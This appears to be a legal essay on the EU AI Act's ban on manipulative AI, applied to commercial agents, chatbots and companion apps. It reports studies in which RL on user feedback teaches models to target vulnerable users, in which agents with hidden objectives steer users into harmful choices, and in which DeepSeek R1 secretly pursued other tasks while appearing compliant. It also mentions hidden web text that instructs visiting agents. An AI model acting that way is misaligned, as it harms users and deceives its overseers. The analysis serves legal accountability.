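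The Commission accepts that the objective of distorting behaviour can belong to the provider, the deployer or the system itself, whose objectives may be implicit. It also points out that providers who intend to manipulate people rarely say so in the manual. A shop therefore can't defend itself just by showing that its instructions never mentioned manipulation.

Several scholars read the ban more narrowly. Zhong and colleagues, commenting on Parliament's 2023 draft, thought that its wording still focused on subjective intention, so a developer could escape the ban by claiming to have triggered people's biases by accident. They proposed replacing "purposefully" with "invokes". Li, Yi and Chen (2025) wrote *Beyond Accuracy*, a legal study of false AI output, after the guidelines had appeared, but they still took "purposefully" to require absolute proof of a manipulative purpose. They concluded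 that the ban would probably miss manipulation that emerges from training, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) thinks that an authority would have to prove intent by a chatbot's creators or users. He discusses a Belgian man who died by suicide in 2023 after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot, which had reportedly reinforced his despair. The company had set out to make an engaging, friendly product, and Krook thinks it would be exceptionally difficult to show that such a chatbot "purposefully" manipulated the man.

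The word "effect" in the ban only partly answers Zhong and colleagues, because it describes the distortion, while "purposefully" describes the technique. A court could require the technique to be deliberately manipulative without requiring the distortion to be planned.

The recital supplies better arguments. It omits "purposefully" when describing the banned techniques, referring only to "other manipulative or deceptive techniques". It also says that an intention to distort behaviour may not be assumed when the distortion came from factors outside the system and beyond the company's control, which may include factors the company couldn't reasonably foresee. This suggests that an authority may normally infer the intention when the distortion came from the system itself. Krook, working from Parliament's draft of the same recital, similarly argues that the Act treats intention as reasonable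 foreseeability. He calls this reasoning circular because a developer counts as intending whatever it could have foreseen.

Whether or not it is circular, this argument makes the narrower reading much easier to satisfy than it first appears, because manipulation is a foreseeable result of rewarding an agent for persuasion. Krook also describes a stricter form of intent that still doesn't require wanting the result. He borrows it from Jeremy Bentham's example of a hunter who shoots at a deer knowing that he will probably hit the king. A shop would be in much the same position if it demanded the highest possible recovery rate after complaints that its agent frightened customers.

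An authority may not need to show purpose if the agent made a false statement. The Commission treats "purposefully manipulative" and "deceptive" techniques as separate categories and applies "purposefully" only to the first, so a deceptive technique needs only to have the effect of deceiving people. This makes the ban easier to apply to an agent that invents a court date than to one that wears people down with true statements. However, the wording also allows "purposefully" to apply to both categories, and the Court of Justice has not yet ruled on which reading is correct.

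On balance, the Commission's interpretation seems better. Requiring human intent would exempt the companies that knew least about how their agents behave, which is hard to reconcile with a law that covers effects as well as objectives. Li and colleagues also describe the ban as limited to manipulation that is both intentional and subliminal, but the Act lists subliminal techniques as only one alternative. A defendant could still argue that human intent is required, because that is the everyday meaning of "purposefully" and the Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts.

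### The objection that software has no purposes

Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, object to the wording for the opposite reason. They argue that "deploys" suggests a statistical process can plan and that "purposefully" implies it has a guilty mind. They fear that authorities will investigate what a system "intended" instead of what outputs a particular configuration produced and who configured it. They would replace the language of purpose with "output-effect analysis".

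This worry has some basis in the guidelines, where the Commission writes that the system itself may pursue an objective. But the Act holds people and organisations answerable, not the system. An authority can also use a system's outputs to identify a technique that "objectively" aims at influence, which is close to what Lasser-Chere and colleagues want. They compare the problem with that of nineteenth-century companies, which courts learned to hold accountable without finding that they had souls. The ban can work the same way, with "implicit objective" as shorthand for the result that a system's behaviour consistently promotes.

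Courts are unlikely to find that software has intentions of its own. Krook points to patent decisions in Europe, Britain and the United States against recognising an AI as an inventor. The UK decision called the AI a "highly sophisticated tool".

Lasser-Chere and colleagues also warn that when an agent critiques its own work, the same statistical process produces both the work and the critique, so the critique is not independent evidence. An authority has good reason to investigate if a collection agent's log contains a plan to frighten a customer, but considerate remarks in the log are much weaker evidence of good conduct. The authority would learn more from comparing the messages that the agent sent to different customers than from either kind of log entry.

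### Manipulation that a user requests

Sometimes the intention to manipulate is clear, but it is the user's. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026) examines how agents can help people manipulate others in their personal relationships. It notes that these cases differ from the Act's categories because the AI may only assist a user who then manipulates the other person.

How much the agent does probably decides the question, because the ban requires that the AI system itself "deploys" the technique. Consider a man who wants his sister to sign over her share of a flat. If he asks a chatbot for a frightening letter, edits it and posts it, there is a good argument that he is the one using the technique. If his agent writes to her directly, reads her replies and increases the pressure whenever she hesitates, the system is deploying the technique in the ordinary sense of the word. The ban protects anyone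 whose decision is distorted, so it protects the sister even though she never chose to use the agent. The man may be excluded as a private user, unless he is committing a crime, but that exclusion does not cover the agent's provider.

### How an agent learns to manipulate

Unintended manipulation often starts with reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries out responses and an algorithm makes the successful ones more likely. Suppose the measure of success is feedback from users:

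1. The model answers a user.
2. The user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, which the training software records as a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that answers like the ones that earned a 1 become more likely.
4. The process repeats over a great many conversations.

None of these steps checks whether the answer was true or helped the user. Flattery that earns a thumbs up influences training as much as a correct answer that earns one. Li and colleagues say the model therefore learns to sound agreeable rather than to be right.

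Training can teach a model to manipulate only some users. In an invented example, 70% of all users approve of an honest answer. A manipulative answer gets approval from 95% of vulnerable users, who make up 2% of the total, but from only 30% of everyone else. Manipulating everybody would lower average approval to about 31% (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.30). Manipulating only the vulnerable users would raise it to 70.5% (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.70). The algorithm favours even this half-point gain, provided the model can tell from the conversation who is vulnerable.

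Williams and Carroll (2024) observed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, in settings that resembled ordinary use. The models reliably learned extreme ways to game the feedback, including manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with the rest.

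The experiment shows that manipulation can arise without anyone asking for it, and that a provider could easily miss it. If 2% of users are vulnerable, someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). Because the users were simulated, the experiment can't show how often real people would reward manipulation.

The same logic applies when a commercial agent is rewarded for money collected or subscriptions sold instead of a thumbs up. The deployer can supply this reward without training a model. For example, the furniture shop's agent could learn from customers' responses by recording which emails led to payment and reusing their wording. If false deadlines get customers to pay, the agent will send more of them.

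More recent experiments cover a case closer to everyday business, in which someone sets the goal and the agent chooses the tactics. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites work by Sabour and colleagues, who gave conversational agents hidden objectives. The agents could steer users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions even when nobody had told them which manipulative tactics to use. This weakens a company's defence that it specified only the goal. However, the objectives were hidden by design, so the finding applies less directly to an agent whose goal is open and legitimate.

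Agents can also deceive the people who give them instructions. Li and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Barkur and colleagues tested the language model DeepSeek R1 in a simulated robot. The model outwardly followed its instructions while secretly carrying out other tasks, such as trying to control other agents. This closely resembles the Commission's example of a system that behaves well only during tests. A simulation provides little evidence of how common such behaviour is, but the experiment makes it harder for a provider to claim that the behaviour was unforeseeable.

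### A definition from computer science

The Commission's explanation of unintended manipulation draws on *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023), which describes manipulation along four dimensions: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues stress that a system may never act on an incentive, but they also note that systems that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so, because their reward tends to depend on what people do.

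In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) applied these ideas to the ban before lawmakers settled the final text. Unlike the Commission, they tie "purposefully" to intent, but their definition of intent doesn't require a human-like mind. A system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects an objective. This definition separates manipulation that happens by chance from a systematic pattern that brings about a particular outcome.

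| Dimension | In the research | Under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | The behaviour increases the reward in training | Not a condition, but evidence that the provider could have foreseen it |
| Intent | The system can be understood as planning towards an objective | The technique must at least "objectively" aim at influence; on the Commission's reading, no human has to intend it |
| Covertness | People don't notice the influence | Necessary for subliminal techniques only |
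| Harm | One dimension of manipulation | A separate condition, and the harm must be significant |

The legal test is broader on covertness than the research definition. Franklin and colleagues partly support this choice. They expect more covert influence to be more manipulative on average, but warn that covertness can be a misleading measure. The law also differs in assessing harm separately from the technique. In one of the Commission's examples, a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking falls outside the ban only because significant harm is unlikely.

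Incentive is the dimension an assessor could most easily overlook, because the ban doesn't mention it, but it is often the easiest to establish. An authority can find out from contracts and settings what the agent's reward was, then assess whether manipulation would have increased it.

### Incidental manipulation and false output

The European Commission does not consider a system to be using a purposefully manipulative technique if its manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken appropriate measures where significant harm is reasonably likely. Similarly, a generative system that incidentally presents false information, or "hallucinates", may not count as deceptive. This is especially so if the provider has told users about the system's limitations and built in safeguards, and if the system is neither intended nor used for sensitive areas such as health,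 education or elections, where errors are likely to have serious consequences.

The guidelines don't define "incidental". The most sensible reading, based on a distinction that Franklin and colleagues draw, is that manipulation is incidental if it occurs by chance, but not if it recurs because it helps the system reach its objective. A lack of human intent can't be enough to make manipulation incidental, because the same paragraph extends the ban to unintended manipulation. Rarity shouldn't be enough either. The models that Williams and Carroll trained on a population with few vulnerable users would have manipulated only a small share of users, but they chose their targets systematically.

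An assessor can therefore look for a pattern in the agent's mistakes. If the furniture shop's agent gets due dates wrong, some mistakes should help customers and some should hurt them. If each direction were equally likely, ten mistakes in a row favouring the shop would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. Such a pattern would not be conclusive, because the agent might, for instance, have copied its tone from aggressive sales material without ever being rewarded for misleading people. But that explanation would not help the provider much, because the Commission expressly includes manipulation learned from training data.

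The allowance for false output should also protect agents less than chatbots. The Commission justifies the allowance by the limitations and current state of generative AI. A chatbot that answers from memory may be unable to check a due date, but an agent with access to the shop's accounts can look it up. If the agent still states a false date, the general unreliability of language models is a poor explanation.

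The allowance for incidental manipulation has a logical flaw. Two agents could send identical messages for identical reasons, and only one would be using a prohibited technique, because the other's provider had taken precautions. But a provider's precautions don't change what kind of technique its agent used. Read literally, the guidelines also imply that accidental manipulation is "purposeful" if the provider was careless, which is far from the word's ordinary meaning. The allowance makes more sense as a rule about responsibility, under which a provider is not responsible for accidental manipulation if it did what it reasonably could to prevent it. The Court of Justice could accept that rule, but would have to base it on something other than the definition of a technique.

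The Commission calls for a narrow reading of Article 5, which is a good reason to give a company the benefit of the doubt when a pattern is unclear or a message could equally be clumsy or manipulative. But requiring human intent in every case would be too narrow, because the Commission's statements about systems that learn to manipulate by themselves would then have almost no effect.

The allowance for incidental manipulation depends on measures taken by the provider, so a deployer, such as a shop that rents an agent, can't be sure it benefits unless it knows what the provider did. The shop has more control over the allowance for false output, because it decides where to use the agent. If it moves a general sales agent to advising customers on health insurance, it may lose that allowance even if the software stays the same.

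## Showing that a person's decision was distorted

The ban's third condition is that the technique aims to materially distort someone's behaviour, or does so in effect. To show that effect, an assessor has to compare the person's decision with the one they would have made without the technique, and nobody can observe that second decision directly.

### What counts as a distorted decision

Material distortion requires both an impaired ability to make an informed decision and a different decision as a result. Suppose the furniture shop's agent falsely tells a customer that only one sofa is left. The lie meets both requirements if it makes her buy a sofa that she would have rejected after comparing prices. If she had already made up her mind to buy it that evening, the requirements are not met, because the lie misinformed her without changing her decision. They are also not met if the agent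 truthfully tells her that a better sofa costs less, because although she may change her decision, she is better informed.

According to the Commission's guidelines, an informed decision requires the person to understand the available options, the risks and benefits of each, and any other relevant context. The person should also understand how the AI system may be affecting their behaviour. Taken literally, that last requirement would make almost every decision people make after talking to a persuasive agent uninformed, since few of them know how it is affecting them. It works better as one factor among several, and it matters most when the agent is using something it has learned about a person's habits without their knowledge.

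The Commission reads "appreciably" as "substantially", which excludes minor influence. For example, a flattering photograph of a sofa doesn't meet that threshold, even if it persuades a few hesitant buyers.

### Whether a likely effect is enough

An authority can act before an agent has misled anybody. Under the guidelines, the technique only has to be likely to distort decisions, or capable of doing so, judging by the circumstances, scientific knowledge and any information about how the system affects real users. One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that pushes people to exercise excessively without rest or water. The ban can apply because the chatbot is capable of distorting some users' decisions in a seriously harmful way and the provider took no suitable precautions, even if the provider only wanted to promote health.

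The Commission takes this standard from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's 2005 law against misleading and aggressive selling. As the Court of Justice sets it out in *Affaire C-646/22 Compass Banca* (2024), the directive covers practices that lead, or are likely to lead, the average consumer to a different decision. But Article 5(1)(a) in the AI Act has only "thereby causing them to take a decision", and the words "reasonably likely" appear later, in the part about harm. A defendant could therefore argue that the ban applies only if somebody actually took a distorted decision.

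Two features of the ban count against this argument. An "objective" of distorting behaviour is enough, and an objective can exist before anyone achieves it. The ban also prohibits placing a system on the market, which usually happens before customers have used it. If every case needed an actual victim, authorities could hardly ever stop a manipulative agent at launch. The defendant's argument is more persuasive when an agent has been running for months and the authority relies only on the agent's effect. By then there should be real decisions to examine, and the authority's case is weak if it can't point to any.

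### The average consumer

When an agent affects a group, the Commission wants authorities to consider the average individual in the group it targets. This test also comes from the directive, whose "average consumer" is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Judges and authorities take account of social, cultural and linguistic factors and use their own judgement to decide how such a person would typically react. They don't need statistical proof that a certain percentage of people were misled. A practice that would mislead only a very credulous or naive consumer falls outside the directive.

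Critics have long objected that real consumers are less rational than this. The objection reached the Court of Justice in the *Compass Banca* case. Between 2015 and 2018, the Italian bank Compass Banca offered personal loans together with insurance against risks not necessarily linked to the loan. The insurance was optional, but the Italian competition authority thought the joint presentation made customers believe they had to take it. Psychologists call this a framing bias, because the way options are presented affects people's choices. The authority asked the bank to leave seven days between the signing of the two contracts, and fined it €4.7 million when it refused. The bank appealed, and Italy's Council of State asked the Court whether the concept of the average consumer should take account of research on the limits of human rationality.

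The Court kept the definition but allowed for cognitive biases within it. Being "well informed" means knowing what any consumer can be presumed to know, not the details of the particular deal, which the trader has to supply. A person can be "observant and circumspect" and still be subject to biases. But someone has to establish that, in the specific situation, the practice would affect a reasonably careful person strongly enough to materially distort their behaviour, and the mere risk of a bias does not establish this. The Court also held that presenting the two offers together is not aggressive in itself, because it involves no pressure, but that it may be misleading if it makes consumers think they need the insurance.

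The *Compass Banca* judgment suggests that the furniture shop's agent doesn't distort a customer's decision merely by offering a sofa and stain insurance in the same message. An authority would need evidence that reasonably careful customers thought the insurance was compulsory, perhaps because the agent wrote "to complete your order, confirm your cover". Under the same judgment, customers can't be expected to know how many sofas are in the warehouse, so the shop can't defend a false claim about stock by arguing that a careful buyer would have seen through it.

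Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, describe the judgment as a cautious update with a rather high threshold. They expect courts in different countries to disagree about when someone has "duly established" a distortion. They also report a deeper criticism, which is harder to dismiss in the case of AI agents: a test built on an average person may miss the harm, because digital markets can detect, amplify or even create individual weaknesses.

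### Messages written for one person

Everyone who sees an advertisement reads the same words, so a court can consider how a typical reader would understand them. An agent may write a message that only one person sees. An assessor could imagine the average customer in that person's position, but each added detail, such as her age, debts or recent divorce, narrows the group until it includes only her.

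Under the Commission's guidelines, an authority may examine how far the system could undermine a specific person's autonomy when the average-individual standard is too difficult to apply or ineffective, for example because the manipulation is highly personalised or affects a specific vulnerable group. The Commission bases this on the Act's reference to the behaviour of "a person". The text supports the individual standard better than the average one, since Article 5(1)(a) doesn't mention an average person.

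Companies can fairly object to being judged by a message's effect on one individual when they send everyone the same message. A shop that sends one honest but clumsy email to 10,000 people can't know which of them are unusually gullible, and the average-consumer test means it doesn't have to guess. The objection is much weaker when an agent chose its words for a particular customer based on information about her. If the shop's agent has a record that she panics about deadlines, the shop can't reasonably ask the authority to judge a false deadline by its effect on calmer people.

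An authority still has to show that the tailoring worked, and studies disagree on how much tailoring adds to persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Matz and colleagues in which messages fitted to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive. It also cites large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) that found only small effects from personalisation and much larger ones from filling the messages with facts. Personalisation is therefore a reason to look at the individual, but it doesn't prove that anything distorted her decision.

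### Influence in small steps

Agents can also spread their influence over many messages, each with a small effect. In an invented example, an agent sends a hesitant customer 20 misleading messages, and each one has a 3% chance of making her give in if the earlier ones failed. The chance that she gives in at some point is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%. But an assessor who tests each message separately may find that none of them "appreciably" impaired her ability to make an informed decision.

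As with combined techniques, the assessor therefore has to judge the campaign as a whole. That can be difficult when an agent sends an email, follows up by telephone and then rearranges the options on a web page, because each record may look harmless on its own. The assessor should also exclude the effect of the lawful steps. If 18 of the 20 messages were honest reminders, the authority can't attribute the whole 46% to the other two.

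The agent's memory can help the authority show that the customer's decision was distorted, because it records what information the agent had about the customer and how the agent adapted. With an ordinary salesperson, the authority would have to reconstruct this from testimony.

### When an agent decides for its user

Article 5(1)(a) is written for decisions made by humans. It refers to the behaviour of "a person", "their" ability to make an informed decision and a decision that "they" would not otherwise have taken. When people let agents shop for them, it is unclear which human decision an authority should examine, and the guidelines don't discuss this.

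Suppose a man tells his personal agent to buy him a sofa for less than €900. The agent picks a poor one because the seller pays the agent's maker a commission, and the man first sees the sofa when it arrives. On a narrow reading of Article 5, he made no decision about this sofa because he had left the choice to the agent, so no technique could have impaired his ability to decide. The Commission has called for a narrow reading of Article 5, which supports this view.

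On a wider reading, handing over the task, setting the limit and letting the purchase stand were each decisions. The Act refers to "a decision" without restricting it to the final purchase, and the directive that inspired the test covers decisions to keep a product or to refrain from acting. If he would not have handed over the task had he known about the commission, the concealment distorted his decision to do so.

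The wider reading is better for this case, but it still requires the AI system itself to deploy the technique. The system deceived him if the agent told him "I only look for what suits you best". If that sentence appeared only in the maker's television advertising, the company misled him without using the system, and the ban doesn't cover that.

Now suppose the man's agent behaves honestly and the seller's agent lies to it, claiming that a pine frame is solid oak. The outcome may depend on how much the man left to his agent:

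| What the man told his agent | Effect of the lie | Has it distorted his decision? |
|---|---|---|
| "Find some sofas and I'll choose" | His agent repeats the lie and he approves the purchase | Yes, if he would otherwise have refused |
| "Buy one if it's solid oak" | The lie triggers a purchase that his instruction ruled out | Arguable |
| "Furnish the flat as you like" | Only the software's choice changes | Probably not |

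The first case is straightforward because the Act doesn't require the system to address its victim directly, and a lie that reaches a buyer through his assistant still misleads him.

In the second case, a defendant would say that the man decided to buy oak, that he would have decided the same without the lie, and that the lie only affected how his decision was carried out. An authority would reply that his instruction shows what he would have decided about a pine sofa. It could add that if contract law treats the purchase as his own, it would be odd for the ban to treat it as nobody's decision. The defendant could answer that contract law settles who has to pay, while the ban protects people's ability to think and choose, which software can't exercise for them. The authority still has the stronger argument, because the man's instruction provides the comparison that is usually hard to establish.

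Under an open mandate there is no such instruction, and treating the software's choice as the man's own would require a very broad reading of the text. Sellers could exploit this gap by lying to buyers' agents rather than to buyers. The gap is narrower because the man will usually decide later whether to keep the sofa or send it back. If his agent passes on the claim about oak when it reports the purchase, the lie may distort that decision.

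A seller might also use hidden web page text, which only software reads, to instruct visiting agents to prefer its products. If a human wrote the text and no AI system was involved on the seller's side, the ban doesn't apply, even if the agents follow the instructions.

### What experiments have measured

Researchers can estimate what people would have decided without an agent by randomly assigning participants to groups, only some of which talk to the manipulative agent. If the groups are large, a clear difference between their decisions must then come from how the researchers treated them.

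Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran nine such experiments on Google's model Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Two groups discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with the model for at least five exchanges. In the first group, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics such as fear, guilt and false urgency. In the second, it had the hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone. A control group read information cards instead.

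The effects were largest in finance, where participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. Among those who initially preferred the fund that the model or the cards argued against, 65% switched after talking to the model with manipulative instructions, 62% after talking to the model without them, and 35% after reading the cards. Participants could then stake a small bonus on their strategy, and 62%, 60% and 52% did so, respectively. With food supplements, the model without manipulative instructions did no better than the cards.

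These differences don't directly measure distortion, because the cards also favoured one side. The experiment compared two kinds of one-sided advocacy, so it can't show how far the model moved people from the choice they would have made after neutral advice. Akbulut and colleagues also suggest that conversation may have helped participants engage with the technical details in finance. If so, some of those who switched were better informed than the control group, whereas the ban applies only when a person's ability to make an informed decision is impaired.

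In the experiments on public policy, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when it was told to use them and in 8.8% when it wasn't, yet people's decisions did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, perhaps because the model used them when people resisted. An authority therefore can't infer how many decisions an agent distorted by counting its manipulative messages.

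Shopping experiments come closer to commercial agents. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 frequent readers of e-books choose a real book to receive. They secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When an ordinary search page put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of participants chose one, about what chance would produce. The share was 26.8% with a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first and 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to promote them, a result that was similar across five leading models.

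Only 22.3% of people who had talked to the promoting chatbot reported any bias. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its intent, that share fell to 14.6%, although 40.7% still chose a sponsored book. Customer complaints are therefore a poor guide to how many people an agent has influenced.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour and colleagues' study of agents with hidden objectives, provides the comparison that best fits the legal question. Its 233 participants talked either to a neutral agent that aimed to benefit them or to one of two manipulative agents. In financial decisions, 62.3% of those who talked to the simpler manipulative agent shifted towards harmful options, compared with 35.8% of those who talked to the neutral agent. In emotional decisions, such as how to handle a conflict, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. The sample is small,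 and over a third of the neutral group shifted towards harmful financial options without being manipulated.

None of Akbulut and colleagues' participants lived in the EU, and results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. National authorities in the EU should therefore be careful about using any of the study's figures.

### From a group to one customer

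An experiment can show that a model changed people's decisions without showing whose decisions it changed. In Akbulut and colleagues' finance experiment, about 62 of every 100 people staked their bonus after talking to the model with manipulative instructions, against 52 of every 100 who had read the cards. So at least 10 of the 62, or about 16%, staked it because of the model. The true share could be higher, because the model may also have dissuaded some people who would otherwise have staked their bonus. It could be at most 77%, if all 48 people who would otherwise have kept their bonus staked it. For any one participant who staked the bonus, the experiment alone can only place the chance that the model changed their decision between about 16% and 77%.

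The same calculation gives a minimum for the other experiments:

| Experiment | Choice | With the persuading agent | In the comparison group | Minimum share due to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Staking a bonus | 62% | 52% (one-sided cards) | 16% |
| Salvi and colleagues | Sponsored book | 61.2% | 22.4% (search page) | 63% |
| Salvi and colleagues | Sponsored book | 61.2% | 55.5% (same chatbot, with a warning and labels) | 9% |
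| *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* | Harmful financial option | 62.3% | 35.8% (neutral agent) | 43% |

In the two rows for Salvi and colleagues, the result depends heavily on the comparison. Compared with a search page, the chatbot probably changed the decision of any given buyer of a sponsored book. But the ban doesn't prohibit replacing a search page with a persuasive chatbot. If the alleged technique is hiding the sponsorship, a company's lawyer will argue, correctly, that the comparison should be with the same chatbot after a warning and with "Sponsored" labels. The difference then falls to 5.7 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. In a case about invented reviews or false deadlines, the authority needs a comparison with an agent that tries just as hard to persuade but tells the truth. None of these experiments included one.

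Even a perfect experiment would leave a legal question open. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a post on a blog about European consumer law, argues that the average consumer's reaction is partly normative, because judges have to decide how much protection people deserve. If 40% of customers believe a false deadline, a court still has to decide whether a reasonably careful person would have believed it.

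For these reasons, studies are most useful for showing that an agent can distort decisions, which is enough on the Commission's reading. They are much weaker as proof that it distorted a particular customer's decision. For that, an authority would want to know what she intended before the conversation, whether she bought within minutes of the lie or a week later, and what similar customers did when the agent told them the truth. The shop may already have data on those similar customers if its agent tried out different wordings at random. If the agent chose which customers to lie to, the comparison can mislead, because those who received the false deadline may have been the most likely to give in anyway.

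If a customer keeps the sofa after discovering the lie, that is weak evidence that the lie didn't affect her decision to buy it, because she may simply have grown used to it. Salvi and colleagues let participants swap their book for a dollar, then told them which books the chatbot had promoted and offered the swap again. The share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points, although the chatbot had clearly changed what many of them chose.

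## Showing significant harm and linking it to the agent

When an agent distorts a decision, the ban applies only if the decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The assessor has to judge how serious the harm is, then trace it back through the decision to the agent's technique.

### The kinds of harm

The European Commission recognizes physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Physical harm includes injury and property damage, and financial and economic harm includes losing money or access to financial services. Psychological harm is the hardest to assess because it can build up for months before anyone notices it, and it is difficult to measure even then.

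One kind of harm often leads to another. In one of the Commission's examples, addictive design makes users anxious, and the anxiety makes them lose sleep. Sometimes the knock-on effects are the only harm. Suppose the furniture shop's agent invents a court date and frightens a customer into paying the €400 she owes. The payment doesn't reduce her net worth, because her debt shrinks by the same amount. But if she used her rent money and loses her flat, the harm is serious, and an assessor who looked only at the €400 would miss it.

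Under the wording of Article 5(1)(a), the harm has to come from the distorted decision, not directly from the technique. An agent that sends a customer threats every night may seriously damage her health even if she never gives in. The Commission mentions AI-driven harassment as a source of psychological and physical harm, but doesn't explain which decision the harassment distorts. If the victim doesn't give in, an authority would probably have to argue that the agent's objective was to make her do so, and that giving in was reasonably likely to harm her seriously.

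### When harm is significant

The Act does not define significant harm or set a numerical threshold for it. The Commission interprets the term to mean significant adverse impacts on people's health or their financial and economic interests, which is nearly circular. It also lists five factors for assessing significance, which it derives by analogy from other EU laws, citing two judgments about protected nature sites.

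| Factor | What makes harm more significant | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Serious, observable effects, or several kinds of harm together | A customer loses her rent money and falls ill with worry |
| Context and accumulation | A bad starting position, or many actions that add up | A fifth misleading sale to someone already in debt |
| Scale and intensity | Many victims, or a strong effect on each | One false claim costs 3,000 families their deposits |
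| Vulnerability | Victims who are children, elderly or disabled | An agent talks a 12-year-old into a starvation diet |
| Duration and reversibility | Lasting or permanent effects, or brief ones that keep recurring | A pension transfer that nobody can undo |

The Commission doesn't rank the factors. It says that long-lasting or irreversible harm typically meets the threshold, but duration can't be enough by itself. A customer who never gets €5 back has suffered a permanent but insignificant loss. Severity has to rank first, and the other factors mostly help decide cases of moderate severity.

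Deaths, injuries, serious illness and the destruction of property are clearly significant harms. The Commission also includes harm from systems that encourage self-harm or serious crime. Bruises and passing discomfort are not normally significant, but they could be if the victims were children, very numerous or also harmed in other ways. The Commission's examples of systems unlikely to cause significant harm include a music service that matches songs to listeners' moods while limiting the sad ones, and simulated phishing emails that trick people to train them.

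The chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking is on the same list, partly because the health benefits outweigh the discomfort. In the Commission's example, the discomfort was also temporary and unavoidable, and the chatbot had no hidden aim beyond promoting healthy habits. Companies might try to stretch this reasoning to cases that differ on these points, such as a lender arguing that it helps customers by pressuring them to take out one large loan to pay off several small ones.

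The guidelines offer little help in judging when a financial loss is significant. Their example is a chatbot that offers fraudulent products and causes "significant financial harms", but they give no amount. It seems most sensible to measure a loss against what the person has, and the "context" factor supports this. Losing €300 does far more harm to a household with €50 in savings than to one with €20,000.

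### From the technique to the harm

The technique has to lead to the decision, which in turn has to lead to the harm. Suppose an agent lies that a bed is the last one in stock, and a customer buys it on credit that she can't afford. If she defaults on the loan, the harm follows naturally from her decision. If she hurts her back carrying the bed upstairs, the lie also contributed to the injury, because she would not have bought the bed without it. But the lie made the injury no more likely than an honest sale would have, and no reasonable shop would have foreseen it.

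The harm need not have happened yet. The Commission asks whether a plausible link exists, judged objectively and by accepted technical and scientific criteria. It gives no percentage for how likely the harm must be, and the answer can depend heavily on whether one measures likelihood per user or across all users. If an agent's manipulative advice seriously harms one user in 10,000, harm to any particular user is unlikely. With 100,000 users, though, the expected number of victims is ten, and the chance that no one is seriously harmed is about 1 in 22,000 (0.9999^100,000).

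The Commission's example of the well-being chatbot that encourages excessive exercise supports counting harm across all users, because it requires only that "certain users" will predictably follow the advice. But almost any popular product is likely to hurt somebody, so an assessor should count only the harm that the prohibited technique adds, and consider what the company could have foreseen and prevented.

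The Commission calls foreseeability "particularly relevant", along with whether the provider or deployer took appropriate measures against the harm. This makes good sense when the harm is only likely, but it fits the Act's text less well once harm has occurred, because the test is then only whether the distorted behaviour "causes" it. A provider whose agent significantly harmed a customer in a way nobody could have predicted might be in breach on a literal reading, yet have a good defence under the Commission's guidelines.

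Harm doesn't count if it comes from causes outside the system that the company could neither control nor reasonably foresee. In the Commission's example, someone becomes depressed because of events in their private life that the provider knows nothing about. This defence is harder to use for an agent that remembers its conversations. A depressed user may have been writing to the agent about his divorce for weeks. The divorce began outside the system, but the agent has stored information about it, and a provider can foresee that many users will confide such things. The assessor then has to ask whether the agent made his depression worse.

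According to the Commission's guidelines, a system's opacity may also affect whether the system is found to have caused the harm, but the Commission doesn't explain whether opacity makes that finding more or less likely. It would be perverse if a provider could weaken the case against it by keeping no records.

### Companion chatbots

Companies sell companion chatbots as friends, romantic partners or confidants, and under the guidelines the ban covers some of these products but not others. The ban doesn't cover an app that uses human-like features to keep users more engaged, unless it manipulates them in a way that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. The Commission's main example of psychological harm is an app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, which may end in suicidal behaviour or risks to others. Many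 real products fall between these two examples.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how AI companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They tested six popular apps 200 times each. In each test, the language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the replies. Some replies appealed to the user's guilt, others hinted at something still to come, and some described physically holding the user back.

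On average, 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps were manipulative, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness-focused app owned by a public benefit corporation, produced none. This shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them, which makes it harder for a provider to argue that the technology makes such replies unavoidable.

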